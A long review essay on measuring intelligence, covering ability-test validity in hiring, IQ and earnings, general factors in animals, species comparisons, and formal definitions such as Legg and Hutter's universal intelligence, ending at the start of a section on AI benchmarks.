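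At a validity of 0.51, the higher scorer of two randomly chosen workers performs better about 67 per cent of the time. At 0.31, the figure is about 60 per cent. Even the lower validity can be useful to an employer with many applicants. If the employer hires the top tenth by score, the average recruit will perform about 0.54 SD better than the average applicant, compared with 0.90 SD at the higher validity. However, Sackett and colleagues calculated that a combination of six selection methods, including ability tests, structured interviews and integrity tests, has a validity of 0.61, which falls only to 0.56 without the ability test. They also estimate that the validity of ability tests varies between workplaces and is below 0.13 in one setting in ten.

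### The replies, and newer data

Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, object that Sackett's team reasoned about how much range restriction there should be without measuring it. The battery's manual gives the SD of scores for every sample, and Hunter had compared these with the SD for the whole working population. Employees' scores can vary less than the population's even if nobody was hired on a test, because people move into jobs that suit them and employers dismiss the worst performers and promote the best. Ones and Viswesvaran would keep the older, higher estimates, which rise with the complexity of the work. Even without correction, the average correlation is 0.32 for professional and managerial jobs and 0.13 for unskilled jobs, so ability seems to matter more in complex work whichever side is right about range restriction.

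Sackett's team then measured the restriction in newer studies that used the same test battery and covered about 38,000 people. *A reply to commentaries on “Revisiting the design of selection systems”* reports that the estimated SD was only 6 per cent larger for applicants than for employees. For the older studies, it cites a re-examination by Jesús Salgado and Silvia Moscoso that implies a U of about 1.16. With that value, the formula raises Hunter's 0.36 to about 0.41. The older studies may therefore need some correction, though much less than Hunter made.

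Another objection is that supervisors' ratings are a poor measure of performance. Cucina and Hayes, in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, averaged results from about a dozen studies outside the Employment Service data. Ability correlated at 0.27 with supervisors' ratings but at 0.49 with hands-on tests, in which examiners watch people carry out parts of their job. Neither figure is corrected for restricted range, so the dispute about that correction does not affect the comparison. Sackett and colleagues agree that their estimate applies only to supervisors' ratings of overall performance. They add that a soldier who repairs a radio in front of an examiner is probably trying as hard as possible, while performance over a year also depends on how hard people usually try. Ability may therefore affect workers' best performance more than their usual performance.

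Recent studies give lower figures still. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance*, a 2023 meta-analysis that Sackett co-wrote, covers 40,740 people in 153 samples from this century. The average correlation was 0.16 before correction and 0.22 after it. At 0.22, the higher scorer of two workers performs better about 57 per cent of the time.

Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A longitudinal meta-analysis of range restriction estimates and general mental ability*, compared 649 correlations from four periods and found an even steeper decline. At the extremes, ability explained 42.3 per cent of the variance in performance in the historical data, after correction, and 2.6 per cent in the contemporary data. They attribute the decline to education. When employers require a degree, the applicants for a job become more alike in ability, so a test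 has fewer differences to detect. If this is right, ability may matter as much as ever for doing the work, even though it is now less useful for deciding which graduate to hire.

*In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025) still supports using the tests in hiring and admissions. For an employer choosing among today's applicants, the best estimate of the tests' validity seems to be between 0.2 and 0.3 when supervisors' ratings are the measure of job performance. The validity would probably be higher if people from the whole population tried the same job, but nobody has run that experiment.

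### Do the benefits level off?

*Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (2021), by Matt Brown, Jonathan Wai and Christopher Chabris, found no threshold above which higher scores stopped being an advantage, contrary to the popular belief that extra intelligence stops helping above an IQ of about 120. The study used four representative cohorts totalling 48,558 people in the United States and Britain. Higher scores in youth went with better results in most areas of education, work, health and social life, and the relationships were close to straight lines. Allowing the lines to bend explained, on average, only another 0.1 per cent of the variance.

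But a representative sample has few people at the very top. Out of 48,558 people, about 65 would have an IQ above 145, and one or two would be above 160. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has many more of them. The psychologist Julian Stanley started it in 1971 by giving the SAT, an American college entrance exam, to able 12- and 13-year-olds. Children who all get nearly full marks on tests for their own age get very different scores on an exam for 17-year-olds.

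The study now follows more than 5,000 people. In one group of 320, who had scored at a level about one child in 10,000 reaches, 44 per cent had doctorates by age 38, compared with about 2 per cent of American adults. Among 1,650 others, chosen for scoring in the top 1 per cent in mathematical reasoning, 4.1 per cent had tenure at a major research university by about age 50, and the group held 681 patents.

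These results do not fit a threshold, because people within the top 1 per cent did not all do equally well. The psychologists David Hambrick and Elizabeth Meinz, summarising the study in 2011, reported that members at the 99.9th percentile were three to five times as likely as those at the 99.1st to earn a doctorate, obtain a patent or publish a scientific article. Some of this difference may come from how adults treated the children, since most joined through talent searches and a very high score could get a child into advanced courses.

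Evidence from Sweden seems to point the other way. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the pay of 59,000 men with their scores on a compulsory military test. Average ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one SD above the mean. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay.

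But the Swedish researchers measured how able the highest earners are, not how much the ablest people earn. Suppose that higher ability raises pay a little, and that one person in a hundred also receives a fortune by chance. Those lucky people would make up the top 1 per cent of earners, and their average ability would be ordinary, even though higher ability would still raise expected pay at every level. A plateau like the Swedish one would therefore be compatible with the straight lines that Brown and colleagues found.

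The plateau is also absent in Finland and Norway. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, repeated the Swedish analysis with Finnish military tests and earnings at the same ages, 35 to 45. The Finnish and Swedish curves are similar for the lower 90 per cent of earners, but the Finnish curve gets steeper at the top. The Finnish records replace the highest wages with a single typical value, which, if anything, should have flattened the curve. Terviö could not explain the difference from Sweden. Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Terviö then found the same steep rise in Norway, using data on over 350,000 men from each country, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024).

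In Finland and Norway, the top 1 per cent of earners scored, on average, only about one SD above men with median earnings, so very high pay doesn't require a one-in-a-thousand score. Invention is more strongly linked to high scores. Terviö cites Finnish research in which about 7 per cent of men with the highest score on a visual reasoning test were inventors, compared with less than 1 per cent of men who scored below the median.

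### Family background and schooling

Children with high scores often have educated, well-off parents, who could help them succeed whatever their ability. In Strenze's meta-analysis, a combined measure of the parents' education, occupation and income predicted the children's adult success almost as well as the children's own test scores did.

Comparing siblings removes much of this problem, because they grow up with the same parents and usually in the same neighbourhood. The political scientist Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*, compared American siblings in 1998 and found that those with higher scores went on to earn more on average. Philippe Aghion and colleagues found that the link between test scores and becoming an inventor in Finland remained when they compared brothers close in age. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2017) found that the link between Norwegian conscripts' scores and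 their risk of early death also held among brothers. But sibling comparisons cannot rule out the effects of differences within a family, such as one child's poor health, and errors in the scores matter more because siblings' true scores tend to be closer together than strangers'.

Schooling is harder to account for because it is both a cause and a result of high scores. Falch and Sandgren (2008), in *The effect of early cognitive ability on earnings over the life-cycle*, partly avoided this problem by using tests that children in Malmö took in 1938, at about age ten, before they had made different choices about school. Higher scores predicted higher earnings up to age 65, mostly because the higher scorers got more education. Comparing only people with equal schooling therefore misses much of the effect of ability. Such a comparison also can't show how much of the benefit of schooling comes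 from what people learn and how much from employers' preference for qualifications.

### A narrow range of minds

These studies compare people with one another, and almost everyone in them has an IQ between 55 and 145. If the relationship between IQ and an outcome is linear in that range, it could still flatten or steepen beyond it, and the data would look the same.

Correlations don't reflect the contribution of abilities that nearly all workers share, such as holding a conversation or planning a day's work, so a validity of 0.22 doesn't mean that intelligence contributes little to work.

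The people in these studies also live in societies built for humans, which may limit what extra ability can achieve. Exams have a maximum mark, most jobs are designed for one person working ordinary hours, and even the most able scientists have to wait for experiments and persuade colleagues. These conditions might not limit a machine in the same way. Many of the outcomes, such as promotions, are also competitive. If everyone's ability rose by the same amount, the same people would be promoted and the correlations would not change, even if society became much more inventive.

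## Animal studies: comparing intelligence across species

Other animals provide a much wider range of minds than any sample of people. Researchers ask whether individuals within a species differ on a general factor, so that a mouse that learns one thing quickly also tends to learn others quickly. They ask separately whether species can be ranked by intelligence, with chimpanzees above mice.

Individuals may differ for different reasons than species do, so a yes to one question does not settle the other. *The causes of variation in learning and behavior* (Sauce and Matzel, 2013) gives the example of scurvy. Most mammals make their own vitamin C, but all humans have a broken copy of a gene needed to make it. The broken gene does not explain why some people get scurvy and others don't, which depends on diet, but it does explain why sailors got scurvy and the rats on their ships did not. Similarly,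 an ability that all humans have and all chimpanzees lack could matter a great deal without contributing to g.

### General factors within species

In 2003 Louis Matzel and colleagues tested 56 laboratory mice from a genetically varied stock on five learning tasks. The mice learned to find a hidden platform in a pool of water, to follow a route through a maze, to find food by smell, to escape bright light and loud noise, and to fear a signal that came before a mild shock. The tasks drew on different senses and motives, so a mouse could not do well at all of them by being hungry or a strong swimmer. Fast learners on one task tended to be fast on the others, and the first principal component explained 38 per cent of the variance in their scores. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* reports similar figures, up to 43 per cent, from later experiments by the same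 group. The better learners also explored more, but lower anxiety does not seem to explain their faster learning. In a 2007 experiment, a drug that reduced stress made mice explore more without making them learn better.

*A Modular Mind* (Amici, Barney and colleagues, 2012) compares the share of variance that the first component explains in animal studies with the roughly 40 per cent that g explains in humans. The similarity is misleading because the share depends on the number of tasks. If every pair of k tasks correlates at r, the first component explains (1 + (k − 1)r)/k of the variance. A share of 38 per cent from five tasks implies an average correlation of only about 0.22. Human tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50, so five of them would give 56 to 60 per cent.

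A large first component can appear without a positive manifold. In *Heritability and correlations among learning and inhibitory control traits*, a study of pheasants, the first component of four tasks explained 35 per cent of the variance, almost as much as in Matzel's mice. But some of the correlations between tasks were negative, and one task's loading on the component had the opposite sign from the other three.

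Other studies of mice have not found a general factor. When Charles Locurto and colleagues ran a similar battery of tasks in 2003, the correlations between tasks were not all positive. In *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice*, 63 wild mice showed no significant correlations between tasks. Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals*, combined 555 correlations from many species and got an average of 0.185 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287). They call this relatively weak support for general intelligence in animals.

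Part of the weakness may come from the tests. Van Horik, Langley and colleagues (2018), in *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks*, gave 31 pheasant chicks nine tasks, including two versions of the same colour-learning problem. The chicks' results were not very consistent even between similar tasks. An animal may be distracted or frightened during a test, and this noise weakens the correlations between tasks. If single tasks have a reliability of 0.4, an observed correlation of 0.185 implies a true correlation of 0.185/0.4, or about 0.46, close to the figure for human tests. Nobody knows the reliability of most animal tasks well enough to make this correction with confidence.

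The evidence from primates is also mixed. Konika Banerjee and colleagues found a general factor in 22 cotton-top tamarins tested on 11 tasks. Esther Herrmann and colleagues found no single factor in 106 chimpanzees, but William Hopkins and colleagues later gave 99 chimpanzees much the same tests and found one that was partly heritable. When Amici's team reanalysed results from seven primate species on 17 tasks, the species and the type of task each explained 17 per cent of the variance, while differences between individuals explained very little. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik reviewed the field in *The evolution of general intelligence* (2016) and judged recent studies consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates. However, they wanted further tests, especially in primates, before treating a statistical factor as general intelligence.

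The psychologist Christopher Chabris proposed a "Law of General Intelligence", under which mental abilities should correlate positively in almost any animal with a nervous system. *Possible evidence for the Law of General Intelligence in honeybees (Apis mellifera)* (Peñaherrera-Aguirre, Sarraf and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on existing data from two groups of bees, one learning about colours and the other about smells. A single factor explained 47 per cent of the variance in one group and 52 per cent in the other. But each group had only 20 to 30 bees and did only three tasks. In the smell group, the supposed general factor correlated at 0.997 with the simplest learning task, so it was almost identical to the score on that task. The researchers stress that others need to replicate the result.

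### Ranking species

Researchers cannot use a general factor found within one species to compare that species with another. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* points out that estimates of ability from one population do not carry over to another. To compare species, researchers have to give them the same tasks.

The largest experiment of this kind, reported by Evan MacLean and colleagues in 2014, tested self-control in 567 animals from 36 species using two tasks. In the cylinder task, an animal learns to take food from the open end of an opaque tube. The experimenter then substitutes a transparent tube, and the animal has to keep going round to the end instead of reaching straight for the food and hitting the side. In the A-not-B task, the animal repeatedly finds food in one place and then watches the experimenter move it to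 another. Searching the old place counts as an error. Species with larger brains did better, and absolute brain volume was the best predictor of success.

MacLean's team had tested few birds, and later bird studies complicated the result. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* (2016) reports that these three species matched great apes on the cylinder task, although a jackdaw's brain weighs about five grams and a chimpanzee's nearly 400. Parrots then did much worse than the crows, even though they are among the best animals at refusing a small reward now for a larger one later. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* (2017) leaves open whether parrots lack this kind of control or the cylinder task measures it poorly.

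Species rank differently again on the A-not-B task. In *Self-control has a social role in primates*, a 2025 reanalysis of MacLean's data, monkeys and apes were the only group to do better than chance, and brain size predicted success only among them. The reanalysis included just three bird species, so it provides little evidence about birds. But if the order changes from one test of self-control to another, researchers can't use any one of these tests to rank species by general intelligence. *The comparative science of “self-control”* (2015) argues that MacLean's study does not even provide insight into how self-control evolved.

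Rankings seem more consistent among primates. Primates have similar hands and senses, which makes them easier to compare with one another than with a dolphin or a bee. In 2011 Simon Reader and colleagues counted published reports of tool use, innovation, social learning, deception and getting at hidden food in 62 primate species, and adjusted for how much scientists had studied each species. A single component explained about 65 per cent of the variance between species, though some of the behaviours overlap, since a new way of using a tool can count as both tool use and innovation.

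Humans' advantage over other species varies from one ability to another. In 2007 Herrmann and colleagues gave the same battery of tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tasks included tracking a hidden reward, comparing quantities and choosing a suitable tool. The social tasks included copying a solution, using another's gaze or pointing as a cue, and working out what someone was trying to do.

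| Average success | Physical tasks | Social tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged two and a half | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | 36% |
| Orangutans | 59% | 33% |

The primatologist Christophe Boesch objected that the comparison was unfair because the experimenters were human, so only the children were dealing with their own species. This could explain part of the social gap, though it makes the chimpanzees' equal score on the physical tasks more impressive. The chimpanzees also matched only toddlers, and human adults would easily outperform them on physical problems.

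### The ant and the nutcracker

Intelligence pluralists, who deny that minds share a common scale, would not be surprised by such uneven results. Their case rests partly on animals that excel at one task, such as the desert ant, which finds its way home by what biologists call path integration. The ant combines the distance and direction of each stretch of its route to work out the direct way back. If it walks 30 metres north and then 40 metres east in search of food, it runs home in a straight line of 50 metres. It gets its direction from the sky and its distance from its steps. In 2006 Matthias Wittlinger and colleagues glued stilts to ants' legs at a feeding site. On the way home the ants took their usual number of steps, which were now longer, and ran past the nest. Ants with shortened legs stopped too soon.

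Clark's nutcracker, a North American relative of the crow, hides pine seeds in thousands of places each autumn and finds many of them months later. In 1995, Deborah Olson and colleagues found that nutcrackers were better than three related species at remembering places but not at remembering colours, so their skill was not a sign of a better memory in general. Oldenburg and colleagues list the nutcracker among the animals whose abilities evolved for a particular way of life, and pluralists conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether a nutcracker is more intelligent than an ant.

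Realists can accept all these facts and reply that different mechanisms can still be scored on the same broad set of tasks, just as one can time a horse and a car over the same mile. The ant would do very well at getting home across open ground but fail to open an unfamiliar box or learn from another animal's mistake. The stilts experiment also helps the realists, because the ant's errors are exactly those of an animal that counts steps to work out where home is. This counts against the pluralist claim that "path planning" is a description imposed by the observer. In one passage, Oldenburg and colleagues have the pluralist say that ants merely follow chemical gradients, which does not fit their own account of path integration.

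The difficulty for realists is choosing which tasks to use when comparing species. Kevin Kelly, as quoted by The New Atlantis, names eight animals, including a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla, and says that no scientific evidence supports ranking them by intelligence. According to the same article, dogs read human gestures and tones of voice in ways that chimpanzees cannot, while crows use tools far better than dogs. A list that gave more weight to reading people would favour dogs, but chimpanzees would outperform ants on almost any broad list. Some formal theories of intelligence are meant to define the list without reference to any particular species.

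### Is human dominance due to intelligence?

People who warn about superintelligence often attribute human power over gorillas and chimpanzees to intelligence, and infer that a more intelligent machine could gain similar power over people. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich attributes that power mostly to culture. He argues that people survive by using tools, recipes and habits that no individual could have invented, and that these developed as each generation learned from the last and made small improvements.

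Cases where culture changed but brains did not can help separate the two explanations. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older, more knowledgeable Inuit in a remote part of north-west Greenland. The survivors lost the ability to make kayaks, fish spears and bows, and their numbers fell. They had strong reasons to reinvent the kayak and had presumably seen others use one, yet they went without kayaks for some forty years. They recovered the lost skills only in the 1860s, when Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them. Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Henrich used this case in a 2011 paper, *The cultural niche*, to argue that individual intelligence is not enough for survival in such places.

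The history of our species supports the same conclusion. Human brains have been about their present size for at least 200,000 years, so better brains cannot explain the population's rapid growth from a few million to eight billion since farming began about 12,000 years ago.

Other cases hold culture roughly constant and vary the species. In 1931 Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their infant son. Gua learned to respond to many spoken phrases but never learned to speak. In 2012 Lewis Dean and colleagues gave groups of children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys a puzzle box with three stages, each building on the one before. In five of eight groups of children, at least two children reached the last stage. Only one of 33 chimpanzees did, and no capuchins. The successful children taught one another, copied one another and shared their rewards. Culture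 explains why humans today are so much more powerful than humans 50,000 years ago, but it can't explain why chimpanzees did not build up a similar culture. The explanation for that must include some difference in what the two species can learn.

It is harder to say whether this difference lies in general reasoning or specifically in learning from others. Herrmann's results support social learning, because the toddlers were far ahead on social tasks before they had any lead on physical ones. But human brains mature slowly, and a child's later advantage in reasoning could come from brain growth, years of teaching, or both. Separating these causes by experiment would require raising children without culture. Burkart and colleagues favour the view that general reasoning and social learning are connected, since young animals build many of their skills from what they learn socially, and species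 with more chances to learn this way may evolve greater intelligence.

The human example is therefore weak evidence that scoring higher on tests of individual reasoning leads to dominance. It is much better evidence that a group gains power when its members can build on one another's discoveries. Machines might gain power in the same way, because engineers can copy what one system has learned to many others.

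## Theory: definitions of intelligence that apply to any agent

A ranking of minds depends on which tasks it includes. Dogs, for example, outrank chimpanzees on some lists of tasks and fall behind them on others. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to avoid this problem by including every task that a computer could set. They condensed some 70 informal definitions into the proposal that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then turned this definition into a formula.

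### Universal intelligence

An agent's score is

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V(π, μ).

The agent, π, is anything that chooses actions based on what has happened so far, such as a program, an animal or a person pressing buttons. The environment, μ, responds to each action with an observation and a reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins the coins if it is right. It should always guess one if the coins are fair, but a good agent will eventually notice if they are biased and change its guess.

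V(π, μ) is the total reward agent π can expect in environment μ, and is never more than 1. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate, including those that involve chance.

K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them, but almost certainly no short program can print the results of a trillion coin tosses. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight in the sum.

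There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because they think intelligence includes the use of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k<sup>4</sup> − 20k<sup>3</sup> + 70k<sup>2</sup> − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers for k = 1 to 4, but it gives 58 for k = 5. On an IQ test, 58 would be wrong only because the rule behind it is more complicated.

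By this measure, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue is less intelligent than a basic program that records which actions have earned the most reward. Deep Blue excels only at chess, a fairly complex environment that counts for very little in the score, whereas the basic program does slightly better than chance in many simple environments, which count for more. A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Unlike an IQ, the score does not depend on how anyone else performs, so it could in principle apply to a machine far beyond the human range.

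However, the preference for simplicity is very strong. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. A hundred bits is about a dozen characters of text. A hospital or a stock market would surely need a much longer description, so success there would hardly affect the score.

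### Approximating the score

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because confirming an environment's complexity would require ruling out every shorter program. Some of those programs run for a very long time, others run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which are which.

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, estimated universal intelligence by sampling. They generated programs one random bit at a time and used each program as an environment. Each n-bit program had probability 2<sup>−n</sup> of being generated, so sampling already gave shorter programs more weight, and a plain average of the agent's rewards could replace the weighted sum. They wrote the programs in BF, which has only eight instructions, and discarded any that took more than 1,000 steps to respond to an action. The first bit of each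 program determined whether to reverse the sign of the rewards, so that an agent acting at random would score zero on average.

They tested most of their agents on 10,000 such programs. When each trial lasted 100,000 rounds, the agents finished in the expected order. MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI, came first, followed by three versions of Q-learning, a standard method of learning from rewards. An agent that only tracked the average reward for each action came last among those that learned. The ranking depended partly on the length of the trials. MC-AIXI lost first place in shorter ones, apparently because it builds a more complex model of its surroundings and needs longer to learn it.

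### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Veness note that a list-based language like Lisp would give more weight to environments that involve lists, and a language like Prolog to those with logical rules. Theorists call the chosen language the reference machine, and changing it can reverse a ranking.

Suppose there are only three environments and two agents, A and B.

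| Environment | A's reward | B's reward | Complexity on machine 1 | Complexity on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 3 |
| Second | 0.9 | 0.3 | 2 | 2 |
| Third | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 1 |

On machine 1 the weights are ½, ¼ and ⅛, and B is ahead:

A: ½(0.2) + ¼(0.9) + ⅛(0.9) = 0.4375

B: ½(0.8) + ¼(0.3) + ⅛(0.3) = 0.5125

On machine 2, the weights are ⅛, ¼ and ½. A now scores 0.70 and B scores 0.325, although both agents behave as before.

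A theorem limits the difference between the complexities measured on two machines to a fixed number of bits, c, because each machine can simulate the other with a translation program. In the example c is only 2, yet the ranking still reversed. Changing an environment's complexity by c bits multiplies or divides its weight by 2<sup>c</sup>, so an agent is guaranteed to stay ahead only if its weighted gains in the environments where it does better are more than 4<sup>c</sup> times its weighted losses elsewhere. On machine 1, B's gains are 0.3 and its losses 0.225, a ratio of 1.33, which is well below the required 16. With a translation program of 100 bits, the required ratio would be about 10<sup>60</sup>, so the guarantee covers only agents that lose almost nowhere.

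Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how extreme the reversals can be. They describe an environment in which an agent gets zero reward for ever if its first action is the one AIXI would take, and the maximum reward if it takes any other. A suitable reference machine can give this environment 99.9 per cent of the total weight. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, and every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. They also prove that any agent a computer could run, including one that does nothing, can score as close to the maximum as one likes under a suitable reference machine. They call the measure, which Hutter helped to invent along with AIXI, "entirely subjective".

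Leike and Hutter call these contrived machines unnatural. The problem may be much smaller with an ordinary language. Legg and Veness got much the same results when they made minor changes to BF, such as using more symbols or swapping the order of the observation and the reward, but they tried only one language. Nobody has managed to say which machines are natural, either. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to identify them by how easily machines can imitate one another, but the calculation had no solution. The measure can probably separate a capable learner from an agent that acts at random, but it can't objectively rank two agents with different strengths.

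### What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

Some critics object that no agent can be better than another in general, citing the no-free-lunch theorems, which the physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert began publishing in the 1990s.

For example, an agent might see three binary digits, 0, 0, 0, and have to predict the fourth. If all 16 possible four-digit sequences are equally likely, then 0001 is as likely as 0000, and the first three digits don't help predict the fourth. An agent that expects the pattern to continue will be right half the time, and so will one that expects it to break. The no-free-lunch theorems extend this result to learning and search problems of any size. Averaged equally over all possible problems, every method performs the same on cases it has not yet seen.

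Scientists normally test several methods on data held back for testing and keep the one that predicts best. Wolpert (2020) points out in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that, averaged over all possible problems, they would do just as well to keep the one that predicts worst.

*Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, by Igel and Toussaint, describes a sharper version of the no-free-lunch theorem for search problems. All methods perform equally on a set of equally likely problems if, and only if, shuffling the answers of any problem in the set always gives another problem in the set. In a search for the highest point in a region, for example, walking uphill makes sense because the ground a metre away is usually at about the same height. The theorem's condition would require every possible scrambling of those heights to be just as likely as the real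 landscape, and nearly all of them would look like noise. Igel and Toussaint conclude that problems of practical interest are unlikely to meet the condition.

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) tested how far real data are from this noise. If all strings of digits are equally likely, the chance that one can be shortened by 11 bits or more is at most about one in 1,000. Real data sets can be shortened by far more than that. The researchers also rearranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images and gave them to neural networks designed for photographs. The networks still learned to make useful predictions. Their preference for simple patterns seems to have helped even with data that had no spatial structure.

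Wolpert would not accept this as a refutation. He never claimed that all problems are equally likely, and he stresses that showing they are not does not establish which method is best. A method does well when it suits the problems it is used on, so any argument for preferring simplicity has to assume something about the world. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is similarly critical of Legg and Hutter's formula, welcoming its wide range of environments but rejecting its appeal to Occam's razor.

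Wolpert is right that logic alone can't show that one agent is more intelligent than another. But people who compare humans with mice or machines are asking about the actual world, where nobody chooses the theory that predicts worst, and where some agents can be better than others across a very wide range of tasks. Wolpert's theorems don't rule this out, but they also don't provide the weights needed to combine results on different tasks into a single score.

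### Learning efficiency and task difficulty

Legg and Hutter's measure ignores how an agent acquired its abilities. They accept that an impossibly large table listing the right action for every situation would count as highly intelligent if it performed well. The AI researcher François Chollet disagrees. In a 2019 paper he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew, how much experience it had and how far the new tasks differ from the old. If two people reach the same standard at chess, one after 50 games and the other after 5,000, the first is more intelligent by Chollet's definition. The table would score badly because its builders put in all the knowledge beforehand.

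Universal intelligence rewards fast learning to some extent, since a slow learner misses rewards while it learns. The main disagreement is about prior knowledge. How quickly a machine learned its skills doesn't matter for predicting what it could do tomorrow. But no builder can foresee every situation, and learning efficiency is a better guide to how a machine will cope with a new one.

Chollet's definition is hard to apply because someone has to measure what a system already knew and how different a new task is. Gignac and Szodorai also object that learning is only one part of human intelligence. They define intelligence instead as the maximum capacity to achieve novel goals. This definition covers other abilities, but it is still hard to decide what counts as novel for a system trained on a large part of the internet.

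José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist, has focused on measuring the tasks. In 1998 he and Neus Minaya-Collado published the C-Test, which consists of letter series like those in IQ tests. They graded each series by the complexity of its rule, which can be computed because the measure includes the running time of the rule's program as well as its length. The series a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9 and continues with m. A harder one, a, a, z, c, y, e, x, has a complexity of 12. It alternates between a series that runs backwards through the alphabet and one that takes every second letter, so the next letter is g.

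The difficulty of a C-Test item is calculated without reference to human performance, so the scale can extend beyond what the best human can solve. Hernández-Orallo also included only series whose simplest continuation is much simpler than any other, which makes the choice of reference machine matter less. The resulting test is narrow. Legg and Hutter object that it requires no exploration, because nothing the test-taker does affects what comes next. In his 2017 book, Hernández-Orallo extended the approach to a much wider range of tasks, aiming to compare animals, people and machines.

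Tests not designed specifically for people can give odd results. In 2011 Hernández-Orallo, Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues put people and a simple Q-learning program into small artificial worlds with randomly generated rules, and the people did no better than the program. Legg and Veness suspect that random patterns suit algorithms better than they suit humans. If so, the test was neutral between species but measured little of what makes people capable in other settings.

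### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject a single scale of intelligence. They call a mind's intelligence "strange" when its pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from the familiar human one. Such a mind can be highly capable and still fail at tasks that most people find easy.

Image-recognition programs are their main example. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet the program labels it as something else. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see, though critics have taken the errors as proof that the programs never learned the concepts. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the errors to optical illusions. People misjudge the length of two lines in a well-known drawing, but nobody concludes from this that they lack general intelligence.

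The comparison is a reason not to infer a general lack of ability from one absurd mistake. Still, errors on easy tasks can matter a great deal when larger tasks depend on them. A system that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, and never notices its mistakes, would complete a 50-step job without error only about 8 per cent of the time. People use a ruler to deal with optical illusions, and a machine with strange weaknesses might also learn to check its work. Judging its general ability requires knowing how common its failures are and whether it can recover from them.

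### Ranking without weights

A more modest approach uses no weights. One agent ranks above another only if it is at least as good at every task and better at one or more. This gives a partial order, which leaves some pairs unranked. In the earlier example, A is better in two environments and B in one, so neither ranks above the other. When the partial order does rank two agents, their ranking doesn't depend on the choice of reference machine.

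But the partial order ranks no agent above another when it is applied to every computable environment. Leike and Hutter prove this by constructing two environments for any pair of agents that would ever act differently after the same history. Both environments reproduce that history. One then rewards the first agent's choice forever and gives the second agent nothing, while the other does the reverse, so each agent does better than the other in one of the two environments.

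The partial order can rank more pairs of agents if the list of tasks is limited. There seems to be no published count of how many pairs of real AI systems it ranks, but we can estimate the share for people. Suppose two people chosen at random take ten tests and scores follow bell curves. If the tests were uncorrelated, one person would beat the other on all ten in only one of 512 comparisons. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, close to the usual figure for human abilities, the chance that one person beats the other on all n tests is 2/(n + 1). That is about 18 per cent for ten tests and under 5 per cent for 42, the number in the three batteries that Johnson and colleagues compared. The positive correlations between tests, known as the positive manifold, therefore let the partial order rank far more pairs of people, but most pairs remain unranked.

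Agents are easier to rank when their abilities differ more, at least if tasks are grouped into broad categories. In Herrmann's study, young children rank above chimpanzees on average, and chimpanzees above orangutans, because neither order reverses between physical and social tasks. If the comparison used a longer list of separate tasks, a single exception would undo either ranking.

The same strictness limits what we can learn about superintelligence from the partial order. A machine that surpassed people at everything except one minor task would not rank above them. Two agents that the order leaves unranked may also differ greatly in power. Clark's nutcracker would probably beat most people at finding buried seeds, so humans do not rank above it, even though people could easily cut down the pines it depends on.

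## Benchmark statistics: is there a general ability in AI models?

Psychologists discovered g by comparing many people's scores on many tests. Researchers now apply the same method to AI by comparing many models' scores on many benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, such as school arithmetic problems or programming exercises, with a rule for scoring the answers. If the models that do best at arithmetic also tend to do best at history and programming, the benchmarks form a positive manifold, and factor analysis can extract a general factor from them.

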